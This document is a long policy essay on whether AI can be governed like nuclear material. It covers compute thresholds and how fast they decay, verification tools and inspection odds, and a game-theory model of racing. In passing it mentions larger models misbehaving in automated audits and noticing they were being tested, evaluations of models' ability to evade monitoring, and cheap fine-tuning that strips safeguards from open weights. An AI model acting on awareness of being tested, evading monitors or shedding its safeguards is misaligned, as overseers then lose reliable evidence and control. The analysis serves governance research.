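| | Who makes or holds it | How visible it is | How easily people copy or replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | A few states | Large plants, radioactive material | Nobody can copy it, and there is no substitute |
| Advanced chips | TSMC makes nearly all of them; cloud and AI companies own most | Easy to count at the factory, hard to find afterwards | Very hard to copy, but newer chips replace them within years |
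| Data centres and their power supply | Cloud and AI companies | The largest are visible from space | An owner can split the work among smaller sites |
| Compute used in training | The developer | Only in the developer's records | Better algorithms replace it |
| Model weights | The developer, or anybody after publication | Invisible | Anyone who has them can copy them at almost no cost |

Chips are the closest match to uranium. Miotti and Ferguson both stressed in 2026 that TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, so an agreement could start by counting chips at a handful of factories. According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues make the same case on the grounds that chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. They also concede that chips aren't radioactive, which makes a hidden stock harder to detect than hidden uranium.

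Ownership of AI chips is much less concentrated than their production. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power equals about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the total at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. A rule that covered only the leading developers would therefore leave most of the world's AI chips uncounted.

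Data centres are easier to find. In *Proving the Negative*, a study of what arms control can teach AI policy, Daley (2026) describes data centres and their power sources as visible physical infrastructure, and suggests that an agreement could require operators to produce logs of how they used it. The logs are essential because a large building full of computers might be streaming films, as Jerry Kaplan objected to Miotti.

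Training compute is closer to what treaty negotiators would want to limit, because it can be used to infer something about a model, but outsiders can't see it. When Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that its models took less compute than people had assumed, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of training compute, cut his figure for one group of Claude models from about 50,000 H100s' worth to about 25,000. His comment is in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

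An arithmetic operation is a less fixed unit than a kilogram because chips can calculate with more or less precise numbers, and less precise calculations run faster. Nesov notes that halving the precision usually makes chips about twice as fast, but makes Nvidia's new Rubin chips 4.4 times as fast. A treaty would have to define which operations it counts, or developers would choose the kind that counts least.

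Weights are what people most want to keep from spreading, but they are by far the worst thing to count. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove a published model's safeguards by training it a little further on dangerous data. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was only six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. An agreement that limits training but lets developers publish what they have already trained would delay hackers by about half a year.

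### How quickly a fixed limit decays

The compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls fast as algorithms become more efficient. This is the main difficulty with counting compute like uranium.

The most useful estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then assumed a simple relationship:

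capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

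Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations because a model trained with that many can do something dangerous. The table shows what it would take to train a model with the same ability in later years if training efficiency improved sixfold each year. It uses the figure behind MIRI's draft treaty, which is that one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second under good conditions, and assumes each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including servers and cooling.

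| Years later | Operations needed | H100s for a run of about four months | Cost of the chips at 2025 prices | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10,000 | $310 million | 14 megawatts |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1,700 | $52 million | 2.3 megawatts |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 280 | $8.7 million | 390 kilowatts |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 46 | $1.4 million | 65 kilowatts |

At first, the dangerous project would need a conspicuous industrial site, though it would use only one two-thousandth of the world's AI chips. After three years, it would fit in a large room and draw about as much power as 50 American homes. The treaty would still ban runs above 10²⁶ operations, but that limit would no longer prevent the kind of project it was meant to stop.

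The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The Llama 2 models alone imply a fourfold gain a year and the Llama 3.1 models twentyfold, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the best methods instead of those with the highest scores, they got ninefold, with a range of threefold to fortyfold. After three years, the project in the table would still need about 370 chips if the gain were threefold a year, but a single H100 could do the arithmetic in under three weeks if it were fortyfold.

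The last row of the table is also the least reliable, because the calculation assumes that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. If most real techniques work like that, a group with 46 chips gains much less from the leaders' discoveries than the table suggests, and a compute limit stays effective for longer. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test whether they do.

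### The Claude models below the line

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer (not the Jerry Kaplan who answered Miotti), wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new records for capability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ to define a frontier model, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports. Kaplan suggested that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever crossing that threshold, even if it did nothing to slow its own research.

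Anthropic had expected otherwise. In March 2025 it said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note on Simon Willison's blog (2025). If the developer could not predict how much compute its own models would need 21 months later, treaty negotiators are unlikely to do better.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the Hugging Face incident fell outside the rules because they relied only on a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs. If he is right, that is a serious failure of the threshold. But he also said that Anthropic can't see other developers' training figures, so it is unclear how he knows how much compute was used to train OpenAI's model.

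On LessWrong, backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would let developers publish their algorithms on the assumption that monitors would watch every cluster large enough to use them. Another commenter concluded that secret projects must be easier than assumed in Plan A, so a pause could not last as long.

Nesov answered that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. "Most" Claude models does not mean all of them, and he guesses that the strongest, from the Fable series, took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. If better methods have since made training three times as efficient, matching the first Fable model would still take about 10²⁶ operations. This is a fair reply, but it supports the idea of a compute limit better than the specific number, because Nesov's own figures put a threefold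 gain in efficiency within a single year.

### Limits that fall

The simplest fix is to lower the limit as methods improve. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has urged lawmakers to use 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because he thinks Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

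If the computation needed for a given result falls sixfold a year, cutting a limit to a tenth offsets about 15 months of progress. By the autumn of 2027, a run of 10²⁵ operations would achieve what one of 10²⁶ did when Anthropic made its proposal. To keep pace, the limit would have to fall every year, and after five years it would be about 1.3 × 10²² operations. Sixteen H100s could reach that in nine days, so inspectors would have to look for computers that a small university department might have.

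David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects to even the first cut. In October he wrote that a draft bill with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that this was about one-hundredth of the 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Anthropic's disclosure four days later suggested that 10²⁷ was much too high for most Claude models. But he is right that the threshold would cover more companies over time, because more start-ups will be able to afford a run of 10²⁵ operations as chips get cheaper. Each further cut to the threshold would bring in more of them.

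How much that matters depends on what the limit is for. A domestic safety law can exempt small companies because its main purpose is to make the leading companies careful, but a treaty against the spread of dangerous AI has to cover small groups, since the ones nobody is watching are its main concern.

### Limits on what a model can do

If compute is a poor stand-in for capability, a treaty could limit capability directly. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. A lower loss usually means a more capable model. A company would promise not to train models below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

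The measure is useful because it sums up broad ability in one number and because a developer can take it before reinforcement learning, during which a model may learn bad behavior.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most serious is that it does not account for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better (lower) loss than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, where o3 scored 149. A limit set between the two losses would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Anthropic tested its own models and OpenAI's in different configurations, but this comparison is between two OpenAI models and the gap is large.

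Loss is also easy to manipulate. 机器之心 explains that a developer could adjust the end of pretraining so that the loss looked worse without harming the finished product. Lastly, a limit on pretraining might push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more dangerous. His evidence comes from four Claude models that had similar training after pretraining. The smallest scored 3.19 for misbehaviour in an automated audit and the largest 2.67, where lower is better. He admits this evidence is thin, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested.

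Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of the finished model's general capability and its ability to evade monitoring, along with a measure of how much of the company's research is already done by AI. Independent evaluators inside the companies would test unreleased models.

Capability testing is probably the best way to regulate a company that cooperates. Its basic flaw in a treaty between rivals is that somebody has to hand over the model. IAEA inspectors can find uranium particles by wiping a wall, but nobody can measure the capability of a model that a government hasn't admitted to having. Inspectors could use capability tests to judge how dangerous a model is once they know where it is, but they would still need to find it through its chips or power lines.

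### Counting chips, and counting all of a company's compute

Supporters of chip controls can reply that the stock of chips turns over quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, today's chips would make up only about 6% of the world's AI computing power in three years, so a register that started recording new chips at the factory now would soon cover nearly all of that power.

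That would work well against a rival's giant project. It would do less against a small one, because today's 20 million H100s, though only 6% of the future total, far exceed the 46 required in the table above. Chips wear out, but not fast enough to solve this problem. The uranium comparison is reasonable for the largest projects and gets steadily worse for smaller ones.

A better argument for compute is that the leading AI companies keep buying it. Kaplan says it is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Companies wouldn't spend that much on compute if better algorithms had made it unnecessary. Much of the money goes to serving customers, but a good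 deal pays for the experiments researchers run to find those algorithms.

Regulators could limit a company's total research compute instead of the size of any one training run. METR attributed 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI itself. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. AI's share falls below half once he allows for the extra compute the company would have bought to keep its faster researchers busy. He concludes that this result favours rules on research compute.

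In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) work out how to count compute. Each company would log all its chip-hours by type of work, convert the different chips to a common unit and publish the totals. In their example, a company puts 66% of its compute into making AI more capable when it isn't holding back, and 20% when it is. By Tadepalli's formula, with labour unchanged, that reduction would slow progress to about 58% of its former pace, which is substantial but far from a stop.

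Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method would not work against companies determined to cheat, though they think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing how compute is allocated, so at least one leading company accepts the principle.

Limits on research compute also have a nuclear precedent. The 2015 agreement with Iran limited the number of working centrifuges as well as the stock of enriched uranium, to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Research compute is more like centrifuges than uranium. Limiting it would give other countries time but would not stop anyone from repeating what the leaders had already discovered.

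### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful missing evidence is how much algorithmic gains depend on scale. Davidson asks AI companies to publish data on this, and they could produce more by training models with old and new methods at, say, 10²², 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations. If the new methods help mainly at the largest scale, small clusters will stay fairly harmless for years, and a compute limit can work if it is lowered occasionally. If they help equally at every scale, the table above is roughly right and no limit on training runs will last long.

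Negotiators would also need to know how much compute each dangerous ability takes. That means publishing the training compute of many models alongside their scores on tests of hacking or biology. Companies usually keep these compute figures secret from competitors. McCandlish acknowledged that disclosure has a downside for Anthropic but judged the issue important enough to accept it. A regulator could also collect the same figures from every company in confidence.

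A more direct test would copy the American experiment of the 1960s in which young physicists designed a bomb from public information. A government could give a capable team only published methods and a sixth of the compute that a leading model had used a year earlier, and see whether the team could match that model's most dangerous abilities. If the team succeeded, the government could try again with a fortieth of the compute. Repeating this every year would show how fast a limit on compute has to fall, and roughly when the projects it is meant to catch will become too small to find.

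## Whether anyone could check that an AI agreement was kept

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could pick up most underground explosions but couldn't always tell a small one from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, but the Americans asked for seven. That August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

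Neither the American offer of seven visits a year nor the Soviet offer of three came from a scientific calculation. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that American officials had earlier asked for 20 visits a year because they wanted to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. That implies about 100 such tremors a year. If one of the 100 was a secret test and inspectors chose which tremors to check at random, they would have a 7% chance of catching it with seven visits and a 3% chance with three. If ten were secret tests, the chance of catching at least one would be 53% with seven visits and 27% with three.

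Time's *Test Ban Chronology* records that the United States had already greatly reduced its demand by February 1963, when it asked for seven on-site inspections a year. President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued at the time that advances in seismology made the American insistence on inspectors seem unwarranted.

Khrushchev worried mainly about what inspectors would see on the way. He wrote in his memoirs that "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". On 15 July he told the American and British negotiators that he would allow no inspections at all, according to the State Department's *338. Editorial Note*, and they settled for the partial ban.

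### An agreement to give warning

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, begins his 2026 article with this dispute and then imagines an AI agreement between the United States and China. It would work like this:

1. Each side declares in advance any training run that will use more than an agreed amount of compute on certain kinds of chip. A run above that amount is a violation unless the other side knows about it and can monitor it.
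2. National laws make AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters keep tamper-evident records, which show whether anyone has altered them.
3. A secretariat that the two governments run together receives narrowly defined extracts from the records. It compares them with inventories of chips and with other monitoring.
4. If the figures don't add up, the secretariat asks for managed access, an inspection in which the host may shield unrelated secrets.
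5. The governments have already agreed what counts as a serious breach and what will happen after one.

Suppose a company has 50,000 chips at a site and declares a run on 30,000 of them. It records the other 20,000 as idle, but the site draws enough power for all 50,000. The secretariat would ask the company to explain, and would ask to visit if the answer was poor.

Under Daley's agreement, either country could train whatever it liked as long as it said so first. Bengio and the campaigners for a ban want much more than that. Daley wants to spare each government an unpleasant surprise, and he assumes that both would value that. His agreement also wouldn't have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing models it had already trained.

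Like Horowitz and Kahn, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) objects to treating AI as a class of weapons. It says it is a "category error" to think that arms control's counts and caps would suit AI. This objection is weaker against a duty to declare than against a cap, although someone would still have to measure the compute.

An AI agreement could copy two kinds of nuclear verification. Panda and McKeon (2026) complain in *Trust, but P(verify)* that people in AI often treat them as interchangeable. IAEA safeguards check what happens inside a single state. Arms control verification lets rival states check one another, and it can range from intrusive inspections, like those under the INF Treaty, to entirely remote monitoring, like the sensor network that detects nuclear tests. Daley's agreement combines the two. Its secretariat would compare records with stocks, as the IAEA does,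 but it would be checking two powerful rivals that both openly have the technology, which no IAEA inspector has to do.

### Inspectors see too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states refuse thorough inspections because inspectors would also learn things that would help an enemy in a war. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why governments sign so few arms control agreements, because a state could always let in enough inspectors that it couldn't hide anything, and that would cost far less than an arms race.

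Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that watches it. Leaving out a factor for how much the states value the future, the first state will keep an agreement if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is what the two sides save by having an agreement, G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapon than if it were punished, and k is the cost of building the weapon. The left side is the reward the cheat risks losing, and the right side is its temptation to cheat. With invented values of 0.3 for λ, 10 for S, 30 for G and 1 for k, monitoring has to catch at least 71% of unfinished efforts.

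That sets a minimum for openness. There is also a maximum, because everything more that inspectors see makes it more attractive for the side that sent them to attack or to build up in response. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible, even when both sides would be better off with one.

AI probably raises the minimum share of secret efforts that monitoring must catch. The model assumes that a state can't hide a new weapon once it has one, which is why the first λ appears on the left. But a government could train a powerful AI system and keep it secret. Without that λ, monitoring would have to catch at least 80% of secret efforts in the example above.

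The INF Treaty is Coe and Vaynman's most encouraging case. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of missile sites anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen too much of American industry. The second round of talks produced a narrower plan to station inspectors at one missile factory on each side, and the Americans devised a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. According to *If you can't trust, then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, for two decades Americans stood outside a Russian factory and x-rayed any container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russians checked an American plant in Utah.

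Besides the sensor, the agreement became possible because the Soviet leadership had concluded that its generals opposed inspections mainly to hide bureaucratic waste and incompetence. The leadership therefore expected foreign inspectors to embarrass the army without weakening the country. How dangerous a government considers inspections depends partly on what it believes about its own secrets.

### How an improvement can backfire

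Daley draws three warnings from this history. The most basic is that evidence of compliance is mixed with secrets. He uses Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) to compare missiles with biotechnology. A missile silo is large, fixed in place and has no civilian purpose. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the building around it may contain many valuable commercial processes.

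A big AI cluster is easy to spot, but the same chips may serve customers and an intelligence agency on the same day. To check whether a training run stayed below the agreed limit, an inspector might ask how many chips there were, how they were connected and how busy they had been. The answers would also show how fast the country could mobilise its computers in a crisis and how its best laboratory organises its work.

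He also warns that better monitoring technology doesn't necessarily help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) makes the general argument that states can use the information collected to check an agreement to gain a military advantage. AI makes this more serious because it is good at combining scraps of data. Somebody who combined harmless-looking monthly totals of chip use with power consumption, job advertisements and satellite images might work out when a company would finish its next model. The country under inspection also has to worry about what a rival's future AI could find in data handed over today.

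He also warns that no instrument can determine how much verification is enough. Politicians decide that, and opponents of an agreement can always ask for more.

These problems make each other worse. Suppose American companies send the secretariat a single total each month. Chinese officials say that a month is long enough to hide a short run and ask for daily figures. Daily figures would reveal when each experiment starts and fails, so American officials offer weekly ones with the details removed. Senators then cite the missing details as proof that nobody can verify the agreement, and demand inspections in China that China would want to match in California. Each step is reasonable, but the two governments end up further apart. A better tool for analysing the data could make things worse, because it would uncover more secrets as well as more violations.

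Daley's answer is what he calls filterability, meaning that the monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. The INF sensor did this for missiles. Daley admits that it is still conjecture whether any system could do this for AI against a determined state. His feedback loop is also a prediction, since nobody has yet tried to negotiate such an agreement, but the 1963 talks stalled in much the same way.

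### The tools and how ready they are

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), is the most thorough technical review. It examines rules for large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months, and draws on interviews with 18 experts. It does not cover smaller projects, which matters if better algorithms make dangerous projects possible on small clusters.

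Verification involves both checking the AI work a state declares and looking for work it has hidden. For declared work, an inspector has to confirm that a model came from the training the developer described and that it passes the tests the rules require. For undeclared work, the inspector has to account for all the computing at known data centres and make sure there are no hidden ones.

| Means | What it could show | How ready it is | Main weakness |
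|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Where large data centres are | In use | They can't show what the chips are doing |
| Data-centre logs | What the operator says it ran | Ordinary logs exist; logs a rival could trust do not | The operator writes them |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the chips did more work than declared | Operators could add them to existing sites, but the analysis isn't solved | Their estimates leave room for hidden work |
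| Devices that copy traffic between chips | Whether the data matches the declared work | Some versions would fit existing chips; the strongest need new hardware | Both sides have to trust the device |
| Chips that attest to their use | Exactly which code ran | Basic versions are common | A rival may have designed the chip |
| Inspectors | Whether the site matches its records | Long nuclear experience, none with AI treaties | They see other secrets |
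| Whistleblowers and interviews | Intentions, hidden sites, false records | Nearly ready | They depend on people talking |
| Intelligence agencies | Any of these | In use | Hard to show the evidence to others |

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement. They say each of six other methods could in principle verify an agreement by itself: the chips, the traffic devices, the sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Several weak checks that fail for different reasons are much harder to beat than one strong check, because a government that fooled the power meters, for example, would still have to keep every engineer quiet.

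The sensors work a little like an audit. During training, a developer saves copies of the unfinished model at intervals. A checker with its own secure computers takes two consecutive copies and repeats the training between them to see whether the first turns into the second. A match shows that the declared run took place. The checker then adds up all the declared computing work and compares the total with an estimate based on the site's power use.

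That last step can go wrong because the checker has to estimate how efficiently the chips were working. If it assumes 40% of their theoretical maximum and the operator secretly reaches 50%, a fifth of the work could go unrecorded. An operator might also design data or code that passes the repeat test even though the original run was different. Baker and colleagues list both as open research problems.

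Chips that attest to their own use are more elegant. The chip runs a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't look into, then signs a statement of which program it ran. The same family of methods could also keep secrets from the inspector, which makes it the closest thing AI has to the INF sensor. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, explains that one country can run an agreed program on its private data and prove that the result is genuine while the other country sees only the result.

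MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot that used such a sealed area on Google's cloud to evaluate Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The program ran only after both parties had approved it, and it needed less than 5% extra computing. But replacing all of Google's proprietary code with open code was too big a job, so outsiders couldn't inspect everything that ran. Google's own services also signed and checked the statement that the evaluation was genuine. AVERI, a research institute for AI verification, accepted this arrangement. That seems fair for a friendly test of a company's product, but the Chinese government would hardly accept it as proof of what Google had done.

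Most advanced AI chips are American designs, so China would be relying on security features built by an American company. The United States would have the same problem with chips from Huawei. Baker and colleagues suggest open designs that both sides can examine, and ways of scanning a finished chip to see whether it matches its design. Existing chips without good enough security might need replacing.

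People are the most readily available source of information. A whistleblower programme needs no new technology, and a secret training run on thousands of chips needs many staff. However, Baker and colleagues stress that it is unclear how well such a programme would work, because that depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. Staff also have to understand what they see, and the OpenAI team that saw the agents' message board in May evidently did not.

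The paper concludes that states could become confident in verification if research goes well, but that until then a determined state could probably get round the chips, sensors and traffic devices. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* dates the start of this young field to a month before the release of GPT-3 in 2020. It also reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development.

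### One cheat among 200 data centres

Suppose a country has 200 declared data centres and one is being used to break the agreement. Inspectors visit 20 randomly chosen sites each year and always recognise a violation at a site they visit.

Their chance of catching the cheat in a year is 20 in 200, or 10%. If the same site keeps cheating and the inspectors draw a new sample each year, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. That might deter a government planning a long programme. But a training run might take only three months, during which the inspectors would visit five sites, so their chance of catching it in progress is 2.5%.

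Detecting a training run after it ends may be too late, because copies of the model may already be elsewhere. Daley notes that a system that detects a run only then "provides information, not a warning". Inspectors making random visits would have to go to 100 of the 200 sites within three months to have an even chance of catching a three-month run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would oblige a host to accept at most 20 challenge inspections a year, so its inspectors would need to know which sites to visit.

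Inspectors could use intelligence to decide which sites to visit. Suppose an agency lists ten suspicious sites, and there is an 80% chance that a prohibited training run is at one of them. Visiting five of the ten at random would give inspectors a 40% chance of catching it.

| How inspectors choose five sites in three months | Chance of catching the run |
|---|---|
| At random from all 200 | 2.5% |
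| From a list of ten that has a 30% chance of including the cheat | 15% |
| From a list of ten that has an 80% chance of including the cheat | 40% |
| From alarms raised by sensors at every site | 89% |

Even poor intelligence helps a lot. The last row assumes that sensors at each site detect 90% of real violations and give a false alarm at 1% of honest sites each quarter. That would produce about two false alarms a quarter, few enough that inspectors could usually visit every site that raised one. If the false alarm rate were 10%, there would be about 20 a quarter, and the chance of catching the run would fall below one in four. Seismographs had the same problem in 1963, when earthquakes could set off false alarms.

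In the example, the cheating takes place at a declared site, which makes the inspectors' job easier. Inspecting a random sample of the 200 declared data centres would never uncover an undeclared one. Only intelligence, whistleblowers or the chip inventory could do that.

Intelligence has drawbacks too. A government that shows its evidence to a joint secretariat may reveal its source and lose it. A cheat that learns how the list is drawn up can choose a site that won't be on it, so inspectors should keep making some random visits even though they rarely find anything that way.

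Intelligence can also be wrong. Coe and Vaynman recount that American intelligence concluded in 2002, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. It obstructed inspectors largely because the office that concealed those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and because the CIA had used earlier inspection teams as cover. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that the programmes continued. An AI company that refused to let inspectors into a building might similarly be hiding a training run, or only protecting a military customer.

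### How sure is enough

A government can't decide whether to sign from these percentages alone. A 40% chance of being caught might deter a government that would lose a valuable trade agreement, but it wouldn't deter one that expected a secret model to make it permanently dominant. The side doing the checking also has to judge for itself how much damage an undetected training run could do.

American politicians faced this choice over the test ban and disagreed. Eisenhower's secretary of state, Christian Herter, would have accepted an imperfect system because he thought it would still discourage cheating, while conservative Republicans in the Senate insisted on an ironclad one. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that Kennedy's officials couldn't agree on how many inspections they needed. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, took a better approach than most of them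 by comparing the risk of a treaty with the risk of having none, and he thought the second was greater.

Opponents could also use real science to support an impossible standard. A country can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Critics of a test ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters pointed out how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the work. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, expects the same fight over AI. Someone can always describe another way to hide a training run, and an agreement that has to rule out every one will never be signed.

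He proposes that the parties test such claims before political positions harden. They would agree in advance which kinds of cheating to test for, disclose who was paying, have independent teams repeat the work and publish how uncertain the results were. The most sensitive methods would stay secret so that the tests didn't teach people how to cheat. A senator could still demand certainty, but it would be harder to present a far-fetched way of cheating as a new discovery.

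Panda and McKeon's first lesson is similar. They argue that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking and planning, although they accept that governments can't ignore the worst cases when a technology is so consequential. They also tell AI researchers that definitions and mechanics are "really annoying (and critical)". The drafters of Daley's agreement would have to settle many such details, such as whether a run that a company splits between two countries is one run or two, and whether a month's pause restarts the count.

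Sources differ on how much verification depends on technology. The Center for Humane Technology's podcast *We Need AI Treaties* attributes nuclear agreements largely to the tools that let rivals check one another. Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, and expect the same for AI. Both views are partly right. Coe and Vaynman argue that talks on freezing nuclear forces failed in 1964 but SALT I succeeded eight years later because satellites had by then become good enough to check compliance. But in 1963 the two sides were only four inspections apart, and choosing a number was a political decision that better seismographs could not have settled.

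Panda and McKeon therefore want the technical work to start now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and technical advisers to be in place before diplomats need them. They propose an exchange between verification experts, so that those who have worked on nuclear agreements and those who work on AI learn from one another. Their article shows a photograph of American and Soviet flags flying together over the Nevada Test Site during the first of two Joint Verification Experiments in 1988, in which each country let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear explosions. In 1990, both countries ratified a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests, which they had left unratified partly because of doubts about verification.

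Daley cites another precedent, the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the system for verifying a complete nuclear test ban. He says AI can't wait that long, and suggests short rounds of tests that could begin unofficially or separately in each country. Neither government would have to open a working data centre to the other, because American and Chinese engineers could build a small cluster for the tests, take turns trying to hide a training run on it, and see how often the other side noticed.

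## Whether rival states would accept limits and keep them

The American and Chinese governments can each race to develop the most powerful AI, or accept limits on condition that the other does too. Inspections help only governments that want an agreement, and these two might prefer to race even if their engineers learned to catch each other's secret training runs.

### When racing stops paying

A simple rule describes the choice. A state prefers to race alone, while its rival holds back, when

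(1 − p) × W − p × L > R

Here p is the chance that racing ends in loss of control, W is the value of winning, L is the loss if control fails, and R is the value of mutual restraint. The left side is the average result of racing. Racing is therefore better than mutual restraint only when p is below (W − R) / (W + L).

Suppose winning is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, and a disaster −10. Racing is then worse than mutual restraint once p, the chance that racing ends in disaster, passes 1 in 14, or about 7%. If a disaster is worth only −4, the threshold rises to 12.5%. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

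| Value of winning (W) | Value of restraint (R) | Loss (L) | Racing stops paying above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 10 | 7% |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 3 | 100 | 1% |
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 35% |
| 4 | 1 | 10 | 21% |

President Trump puts p at roughly zero. Two days before Bengio spoke to AFP, he called fears that AI could end humanity "things that won't happen" (Mills, 2026, *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race*). If he is right, L doesn't matter, and a state should race whenever winning is worth more than restraint. He also thinks AI will be bigger than the industrial revolution, which makes W large. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accepts that some dangers are real and still wants to win, so he seems to differ from Bengio mainly over W.

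Bengio thinks both the probability of catastrophe (p) and the loss it would cause (L) are high. He wrote that no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable, which in effect makes L so large that racing is never worthwhile. He tells people who want to beat China that neither country could control such a system, so he thinks p is high even for the winner.

Experts' estimates of the danger vary widely. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), writing for MIRI in *The Problem*, recall that Geoffrey Hinton has at different times given 10% over 20 years and more than 50%. They themselves expect that building superintelligence with today's methods would cause extinction.

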